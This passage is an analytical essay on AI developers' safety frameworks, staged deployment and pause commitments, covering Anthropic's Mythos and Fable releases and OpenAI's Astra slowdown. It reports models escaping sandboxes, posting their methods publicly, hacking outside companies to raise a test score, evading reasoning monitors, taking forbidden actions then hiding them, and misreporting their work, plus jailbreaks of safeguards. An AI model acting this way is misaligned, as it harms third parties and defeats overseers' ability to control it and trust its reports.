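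GovAI's list omits a fourth option: Anthropic could have kept the pause but let someone else decide when the escape clause applied. That would have reduced the temptation in the second option, since Anthropic would have had to convince an outsider that its models added little risk. But Anthropic says that no established organisations do this kind of work, and Karnofsky is wary of giving a reviewer so much influence before anyone has tried it.

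### The first hard threshold

Within nine months of the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's most serious threshold, which concerns AI that automates AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal speed, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely.

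Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, it would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Even this exact definition left room for disagreement. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR examined an unredacted version and, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

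Anthropic had also changed the definition on July 8, a week before the date the report covered. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays level. Anthropic said it wanted to detect self-reinforcing progress, which is sensible. But when a company adjusts a threshold it is about to reach, outsiders will wonder whether the result depended on the measurement or the new wording.

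On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build rather than any current one. Karnofsky read the old policy as calling for defences against state-backed thieves, or a pause, after a similar finding. Version 3 calls for the security projects, systematic tests of Claude's tendencies, published results with outside review, and comprehensive records of AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour.

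Karnofsky can claim some support from this. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which is hard to imagine if the declaration had meant stopping work. But a company preparing to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to tell investors such things, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The finding is also hard for anyone else to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. GovAI's worry about self-reporting applies here in a milder form, because an outsider saw the evidence but couldn't share it.

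The announcement also exposed a gap in the drafting. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the automation threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't cross that threshold. So the company has met the threshold but perhaps none of its models has, and it isn't obvious whether a review is required yet. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promises a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. Anthropic would have had less to explain if it had tested the clause on a few hypothetical cases before publishing it.

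### When rivals don't match the promise

Nearly every company that worries about falling behind wants some way to respond to less careful rivals. Before 2026, Anthropic planned for strong future safeguards by default and could lower them if other companies didn't adopt similar ones. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

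In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor just has one better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

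Both promises to delay depend on knowing about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive competitor could keep either promise from ever applying. Anthropic admits that it will often have too little information and will have to use its judgment. As a result, the promises are hard to rely on, even though Anthropic could not easily break them.

The starting point also matters when two equally careful companies promise to match each other's safeguards. If both start with strong safeguards and may lower them only when the other does, they can keep them strong indefinitely. But if both start with weak safeguards and have to raise them only when the other does, they can stay weak indefinitely, even if each would prefer that both were strong, because the promise doesn't require either company to move first.

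OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards, but OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind kept more flexibility in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

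As written, OpenAI's clause is the best of these, because the company can't use it without publicly admitting that it has. But the clause only requires OpenAI to stay slightly more protective than a rival, which is very little if the rival has almost no protections. A company that copied the clause should add a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on anyone else, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 protections.

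### When the law enforces whatever a company wrote

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework risked mainly its reputation. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which commits them to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its most serious risks are acceptable.

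These laws should increase *p*, because breaking a promise now carries a heavier penalty. But the company still chooses most of the words, and each ambitious commitment gives it another way to break the law. If the directors write "twelve weeks of outside testing" and stop after eleven, they may have broken the law, while a rival that writes "appropriate testing" and stops after two probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer will recommend the rival's wording, and the public may end up with frameworks that require so little that companies follow them perfectly. Downs and colleagues found the same problem in treaties.

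Anthropic responded by separating the two functions. It meets its legal duties through other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This lets it set itself ambitious goals without making every miss a legal violation, but it also means that regulators enforce the less ambitious document. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work, that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

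Vague wording can also help a company defend itself against claims that it broke a commitment. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as high-risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any such model, and the group said OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

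Lawmakers can limit this problem by specifying what a framework must cover, and both California and the EU do so to some extent. California also makes companies publish any material change to a framework, with reasons, within 30 days. But neither tells a company exactly how much risk is acceptable. One of Anthropic's critics asked why the EU Code, which already makes companies stop if risks are unacceptable, hadn't prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The main reason is probably that companies largely decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

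### Drafting the directors' framework

The directors can now put their testing promise into a framework. They should say in the main text, next to each clause, how firmly they mean it, because Anthropic's worst trouble came from readers who mistook an implied, conditional promise for an explicit, absolute one.

| Clause | How firm it is | Who can tell if the company falls short |
|---|---|---|
| At least six weeks of outside testing before every release | Binding, whatever rivals do | The laboratory |
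| Twelve weeks, unless the directors use the priced escape clause | Binding | The laboratory |
| Help the laboratory train twice as many testers by the end of next year | Public goal | Anyone who reads the laboratory's staff numbers |
| Give up the escape clause once the two nearest rivals accept the same rule | Conditional on rivals | The laboratories that test the rivals' models |
| Twelve weeks for every developer, with no exceptions | Recommendation to governments | Nobody, since the company promises nothing |

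The goal is there because the shortage of testers is one of the obstacles to a stronger promise. If the company misses it, the directors should explain why, but they won't have broken their word. They should name the two rivals in the conditional clause now. Otherwise they can always find another competitor that hasn't signed.

They should also try out the wording before they publish it. They could give the draft to someone who wants to release a model after five weeks and ask that person to find a reading that allows it. If "testing" could include time when the laboratory has the model but its staff are on holiday, it is much better to find out when no model is waiting to be released.

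## Use staged deployment in place of one large promise

However long the directors test a model, they still have to decide whether to release it to everybody while customers are waiting for it. Staged deployment splits that decision into smaller ones, called *gates*, with one before each release to a wider group of users.

### Why a small refusal is easier to keep

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would earn $100 million a month if anyone could buy it. Keeping a promise to withhold it for a year would cost the company $1.2 billion. If the company instead sells it only to a few vetted customers, earning $30 million a month, and promises not to expand access before next month's review, keeping that promise costs only $70 million. Directors might well keep this smaller promise even if they would break the year-long one.

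They would also know more at each review. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in the first 10,000 uses, 63 percent in the first 100,000 and 95 percent in the first 300,000. In general, it takes about 3N uses to have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that appears once in N uses. This assumes that somebody notices the fault and that the first group uses the model much as later groups will. The second assumption is probably false if the first group is vetted security firms, because few of them want to attack anyone.

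A model is also easier to withdraw early on. Fifty customers who have had it for a month can go back to their old tools, but millions who have reorganised their work around it will object loudly.

Splitting one promise into several gives a company more chances to break one. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of holding each of four gates, it has only a 41 percent chance of holding all four. But if it skips the third gate, it has still had the benefit of the first two.

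OpenAI tried staging in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media, so it published the smallest version in February and one with 355 million parameters in May, and held back the versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company released the two larger versions after finding minimal evidence of misuse and learning more from outside partners. The four releases took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

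OpenAI released larger versions of the model over time instead of gradually giving more people access. It couldn't take a version back once people had downloaded it, so evidence of harm could only have stopped the next release. A lack of misuse of a small model is also fairly weak evidence about whether people would misuse a larger one.

### Setting up the gates

A developer has five things to settle before it lets anyone in:

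1. **The groups.** The list should start with the company's own staff. The directors might choose twenty employees on isolated computers, then all employees, then fifty outside organisations and finally the public.
2. **The evidence that opens each gate.** "No serious problems" is too vague, because a group that hardly uses the model will report none. The directors could require 300,000 logged sessions and 1,000 hours of attempts by outsiders to get past the filters, and write down which results would count as failure.
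3. **Who decides.** Opening a gate should take the agreement of both the directors and the testing laboratory, but either should be able to close one.
4. **The default.** If the evidence is missing, the gate stays shut. It helps to give the current group's access an end date as well, so that the company has to do something to continue rather than something to stop.
5. **How to withdraw access.** The company needs to be able to cut off one group without cutting off the others. It should also keep the previous model running, so that withdrawal leaves customers with a worse service instead of none.

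### Mythos behind the gate

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public. In early April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools.

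In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely. He thinks the reason was much more specific this time, because OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution, whereas Mythos would have given anyone with a credit card the means to attack nearly all the world's software.

Anthropic withheld Mythos, a very valuable product, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it to. Anthropic noted this in a footnote to the system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. It had recently given up a general promise to pause. This is some evidence that companies can withhold a model when the danger is concrete and they have another use for the model in the meantime.

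Its promise was conditional and rather loose. It hoped to eventually offer similar abilities to all its users, once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Anthropic's position on going further |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations | General release only with new safeguards |
| May 22 | The same organisations | No company has safeguards that are strong enough |
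| June 2 | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements | The safeguards still don't exist |
| June 9 | The public, for Fable 5; existing partners, for Mythos 5 | The safeguards are now robust enough |
| June 12 | Nobody, for either new model | It disagrees with the government order but complies |
| July 1 | The public again, for Fable 5; some US organisations, for Mythos 5 | It will widen access to Mythos together with the government |

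Anthropic learned from the restricted stage that Mythos could find flaws much faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mythos also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated as serious and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as it had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and others who maintain open-source code, and they had fixed 75. Some of them asked Anthropic to slow down.

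A developer could hardly have learned this from internal tests. It also suggests that wider release could depend on defenders having repaired most of the flaws the model can find. Anthropic made it depend on the model's safeguards instead, which is reasonable if they hold, but if they fail, the unrepaired flaws are still there.

### Fable and the June release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival's model, and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity restrictions, at first only to Glasswing partners. It planned to let other security organisations apply for access and to set up a separate scheme to give biologists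 the biology abilities but not the hacking ones.

The split let Anthropic decide separately which abilities to give to whom, instead of making a single decision about releasing the model. Anthropic kept the arrangement in later versions. By the time it announced version 5.2 in November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic based the timing of the June release on evidence or on a schedule. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, the company wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release, but it had them a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also remarks on how quickly the company went from restricting the model to selling a public version, which took less than three months.

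A fairly charitable explanation is that Anthropic couldn't yet make safeguards both strong and precise, which it described as the challenge on June 2. Fable's safeguards were strong but imprecise, blocking most questions about biology and chemistry and many harmless ones about software. If a company releases a model early, before it can achieve both, annoying its customers is much better than putting everyone else at risk.

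Anthropic also had real evidence. It had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and hadn't found one. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. If Anthropic had set the date on the evidence alone, it would probably have let the institute finish. It wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, which suggests that it launched as soon as it could defend doing so.

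Outsiders can't check whether safeguards are "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse." If Anthropic had promised in April to wait until the institute had searched for 500 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, anyone could have seen in June whether it had waited. As it is, we can't tell whether the safeguards met the original standard or Anthropic changed it.

A company can also widen access after a public release by loosening the filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update that made the biology safeguards block fewer harmless requests, and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* describes similar changes in the next version. Such changes may be justified, since the original filters were deliberately too strict. But each change gives the public new access, so each should pass through its own gate.

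### Three days later

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30.

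A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, even after a public launch. But Anthropic could only withdraw Fable 5 from everyone at once, and wouldn't have done so by choice. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. It may well have been right about the jailbreak. But having more users makes a recall more disruptive without making the flaw less dangerous, and it also means more people might exploit the flaw.

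Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed beforehand on how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that rates jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little skill they need, and how easy they are to discover. For the worst cases, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately. To make the scale a rule for withdrawal, Anthropic would also have to name a score at which it would switch the model off.

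### How staging goes wrong

The gate between two stages of a deployment can open by default. When OpenAI introduced its model GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. In the same announcement, it said that it planned to make the model generally available "in the coming weeks" and that this sort of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. Quartz (2026) reports that the public release began on July 9, after the Trump administration approved it. The government's approval made this a real gate, but OpenAI had announced roughly when it expected the gate to open before the preview could produce any results.

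Setting an early date for the next stage is a sign that the stages are just a launch schedule. One such date is weak evidence, since the company can still choose to miss it. But if a company has run ten staged releases and opened every gate on time, it is probably just following a schedule.

Customers' reliance on a new model can make it too costly to withdraw long before everyone has access. During early testing, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. A business that has planned its year around such a tool will resist losing it. Outsiders can check whether the developer still offers the previous model and whether its contracts let it suspend the new one without compensating customers. They can also notice whether the developer responds to a newly found flaw by talking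 mostly about the danger or about the inconvenience to customers.

The company's own staff usually get a model before it has passed any gate. Anthropic added a gate for Mythos. For 24 hours, it kept the model out of the tools that let it act on the company's computers, while a small team ran about a dozen quick assessments. The team found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, in a few dozen significant incidents.

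In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to break out of a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher received an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. On another occasion, somebody asked it to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone else's too.

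The 24-hour check was too short to find such behavior reliably. Early versions took forbidden actions and then tried to hide them in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so a team would have needed at least 300,000 interactions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one case. Anthropic changed the training in response to the incidents, so the internal stage served its purpose, but the company admits it hadn't known how risky that stage was.

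The system card's dates show that staff had the model about six weeks before any partner did, and after a single day of checks. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a developer doesn't publish the date of first internal use. Companies have started to restrict early internal use. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its next major model after Sol, had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

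A rival's release can also influence when a developer widens access. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. This can be an honest reason to widen access, because withholding an ability protects fewer people once anyone can get it elsewhere, but it can also be an excuse. If a developer opens a gate within days of a competitor's launch and cites the competitor rather than its own tests, the launch probably determined the timing. Anthropic justified Fable mainly by its own safeguards, so the June release doesn't clearly fit this pattern.

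### Does staging only postpone the refusal?

A sceptic could say that none of this removes the hard decision. If every monthly review in the opening example ends in "not yet", the company gives up $840 million over the year, which isn't far from the $1.2 billion that looked too much to ask. By then it also has customers who want more and a sales team with nothing new to sell. Opening the final gate is worth the most money, so the company may break that promise after keeping all the others, even though it protects the most people.

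This is largely right about models that never become safe enough to release. But many models do become safe enough, and a delay can make the eventual decision easier. While access to Mythos was restricted, defenders repaired software and Anthropic built classifiers. In June, Anthropic could release the model to the public and withhold only some abilities. A company is much more likely to keep up a refusal that affects 5 percent of sessions than one that affects all of them.

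To avoid just postponing the problem, the developer should say at the start that the last gate may never open, and plan its finances to survive on revenue from the earlier groups. If it has already told investors to expect a public release by the autumn, it has more or less decided to release. Developers do sometimes refuse to release at this stage, as Anthropic did when it halted general releases of new advanced models in November 2026.

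Staged deployment can't contain every danger. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, without any filters, and no later decision by the developer can change that. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the launch. A developer therefore needs to secure the weights before the first stage begins. The same applies if it plans to publish them, because it can't recall downloaded copies. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, which could have stopped the model only before its release.

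Restricting outsiders' access doesn't help either if a model does harm while its developer is still testing it. Gangwar reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. The people who might have downloaded it weren't in any of Anthropic's groups.

Staging is also a poor way to learn about disasters. A developer that waits long enough to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault should expect the fault to occur about three times in that period. That is tolerable if each occurrence is a fraudulent email, but not if it is an engineered virus. For harms that severe, the developer has to rely on tests and on near misses, such as failed attempts to get the model's help, and it has to decide before giving anyone access what would make it stop the deployment.

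## Set pause conditions that will be acted on

A developer may also have to pause before release, while it is still training a model or only its own staff are using it. A promise to pause at this stage is harder to keep than a promise to withhold a finished product, because a company that stops training falls behind every rival that continues, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it has stopped.

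### Four forms of pause

| Form | What triggers it | Who can check | Why it might not be honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause at a capability threshold | Tests show that a model can do something dangerous | Mostly the company | Staff may avoid finding that the model has reached the threshold |
| Pause unless safety is shown | The company can't make a good enough case for going ahead | Whoever reviews the case | The company may settle for a weak case, since a strict standard could stop it for years |
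| Pause if rivals also pause | Named rivals stop | Someone with access to all of them | A rival may refuse, or carry on in secret |
| Pause required by law | An authority's finding, or a fixed waiting period | Inspectors with legal powers | Lawmakers may not pass it, officials may not use it, and it may not reach foreign rivals |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to pause unilaterally at a capability threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt the model's development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether a model has reached the level, and top management can reject the advice.

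This pause is easier to end than it looks, because a company could specify safeguards in an afternoon. Another part of the framework partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether those safeguards are sufficient.

A commitment to pause unless safety is shown puts the burden of proof on the company. The 2023 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came close to this by allowing further development only of models whose risk, with safeguards in place, was below "critical". The difference from a capability threshold matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. A company with a threshold carries on until its tests show that the model has crossed it, while one that must demonstrate safety pauses until it has done so.

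Conditional pauses are easier to offer. Scientific American reported that in June 2026 Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors. A hostile blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse.

A law would remove the need for rivals' consent, at least within one country. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei wants authorities to be able to stop the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself is trying out a wait of only 14 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training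 a new AI model* attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. That may be right, but a long wait does a company much less harm if its rivals have to wait too, so the gap needn't be hypocrisy.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky's case against pausing alone is most persuasive in what he calls the grey zone, where a company can neither show that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. Anthropic spent more than nine months in that position over biological weapons. If it had paused, it would have had no evidence to convince its rivals to pause too. It would have lost revenue, influence and the chance to study the newest models, perhaps over a danger that didn't exist.

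One reply is that the pause would itself have been evidence, because companies don't lightly give up that much. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 percent chance that a company has found something seriously wrong. A company that had found something would pause 80 percent of the time, and a company that hadn't would pause 10 percent of the time. If the company pauses, outsiders should raise their estimate to

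(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

If pausing were so easy that half the companies with nothing to report did it for the publicity, the same pause would raise the estimate only to 29 percent. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point more rudely in September when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know they only wanted rules that suited them.

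The reply works only if outsiders believe that the pause hurt the company, and it is often unclear whether it did. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning its November delay made headlines, although Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Rivals also have a motive to explain a pause away.

A formal commitment to pause makes a pause more likely, but outsiders learn less about the danger from a required pause than from a voluntary one. If a company has promised to stop whenever it can't prove safety, its stopping shows only that it couldn't prove safety, which everyone in the grey zone already knew.

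### When "I will pause if you do" holds

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory term for a situation in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Whether the AI companies are in one depends on how much danger they think they themselves face.

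Suppose two firms, A and B, decide each month whether to pause. If both pause, each gets 10. If only one pauses, it loses 6 as customers leave, and the other gains 4. Each firm that carries on also does expected damage *h* to both firms, through accidents, lawsuits and government crackdowns. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Damage (*h*) | Both pause | You pause alone | You carry on alone | Both carry on |
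|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | −3 | 7 | −4 |

If *h* is 3, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm gets 11 by carrying on while the other pauses, so both firms have a reason to cheat on a pledge of "I will pause if you do."

If *h* is 5, the promise is self-sustaining. A firm that expects the other to pause gets 10 by pausing too and only 9 by carrying on. But if it expects the other to carry on, it should do the same, since 0 is better than −1. Pausing is therefore the better choice only if a firm is more than 50 percent confident that the other will pause. If *h* is 7, a firm should pause whatever the other does, so it doesn't need a promise.

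So persuading a rival that the danger is real can have the same effect as enforcement. This may partly explain why attitudes changed in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading advocate of faster development, but Axios reports that he described the breach as the first he had felt "viscerally", and that he began to talk about pacing.

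When *h* is only 3, the firms need some way to enforce the promise, and the threat of going back to racing may be enough. A firm that cheats gains 1 a month until the other notices, and then loses 6 a month because both carry on. If *d* is the chance that each month will be followed by another like it, and the other firm takes *n* months to notice, cheating doesn't pay as long as

dⁿ ≥ 1/7

With a *d* of 0.8, the promise holds if firms notice cheating within eight months. With a *d* of 0.5, they must notice within two. A month may be the last because one firm has got so far ahead that the other can't punish it. The faster AI progresses, the sooner the firms need to detect cheating.

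A fine could also keep both firms to the pause. If the fine for carrying on is more than 1, neither firm has a reason to cheat on a rival that is pausing. If it is more than 3, pausing is better whatever the other firm does, and the conditional promise becomes unnecessary.

Now let *h* be 5 again, so that A and B can trust each other, and add a third firm, C, which carries on and takes 3 from each firm that pauses. If A and B both pause, each gets 10 − 3 − 5 = 2. If A resumes while B pauses, A gets 10 + 4 − 5 − 5 = 4. B has the same reason to resume, and if all three carry on, each gets −5.

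The agreement breaks because C takes customers from A and B, not because of C's accidents, which A and B suffer either way. If C could take less than 1 from each, A and B would still keep their promise, so a weak competitor is tolerable until it catches up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei making a similar argument about China. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead after that.

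A and B could instead promise to pause only if C does too. C gets 11 if the others pause without it, 10 if it joins them and −5 if everyone carries on, so it should join if it believes they would otherwise resume. But if C thinks the danger is imaginary, it also expects 10 from a race, so the threat gives it no reason to join. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that in September President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a Cold War playbook. A conditional promise won't persuade people who hold those views.

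### What OpenAI paused in August

OpenAI has published two statements about what it stopped in August, and neither describes a general halt. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level, though it had not yet rated the model Critical. It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls.

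On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, which the company attributed to both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold until smaller experiments produced more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Some training and testing of Astra continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

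Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown on Astra. The framework's 2025 text partly supports this. It calls for a halt once a model reaches the Critical level, and for extra safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach it. The extra security for Astra fits the second requirement. The two-week pause and the hold on the largest run seem to go further, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

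OpenAI was in the grey zone on August 7 and slowed down anyway, so the grey zone doesn't always make a pause impossible. It left the grey zone within four weeks, when its *Safety overview* (2026) rated Astra Critical on September 3. OpenAI released Astra to the public the same day. Perhaps hacking is easier to measure than help with biological weapons, because testers can let a model attack a practice system and see whether it gets in.

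The framework allows OpenAI to rate a model Critical and release it at once if the safeguards are good enough, though this may look like a breach. OpenAI had isolated its systems more strictly and added monitoring, and *Path to Astra* says the company would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. The paper also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers asked it to. An outside judge might have wanted that problem solved before release, but the framework left the decision to OpenAI.

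### What four companies endorsed on September 12

On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of three rival companies supported it within nine hours. According to Berkowitz, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right," Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier," and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed working through.

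None of them promised to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted developers to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, then agree among themselves on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally extend this to authoritarian countries through their governments. The article notes that he wasn't asking for a halt to training, and he named no capability at which anyone would stop. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed even this plan in their replies.

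The four companies therefore shared an aspiration, but the only commitment was to let in evaluators, which Anthropic made and Altman matched. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in, but finds that they haven't given the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Full access matters for any conditional pause because evaluators are the people who would notice cheating. Amodei also warned that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

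OpenAI soon had to use a much narrower pause condition. Under the rules it described in August, its safety staff are expected to pause whatever set off a top-priority alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20 an agent in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours after the alarm. If this was a top-priority alarm, the run lasted about two hours longer than the rule allowed.

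OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. It also cancelled the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had sometimes acted without permission in tests and misreported what it had done.

### What Anthropic halted in November

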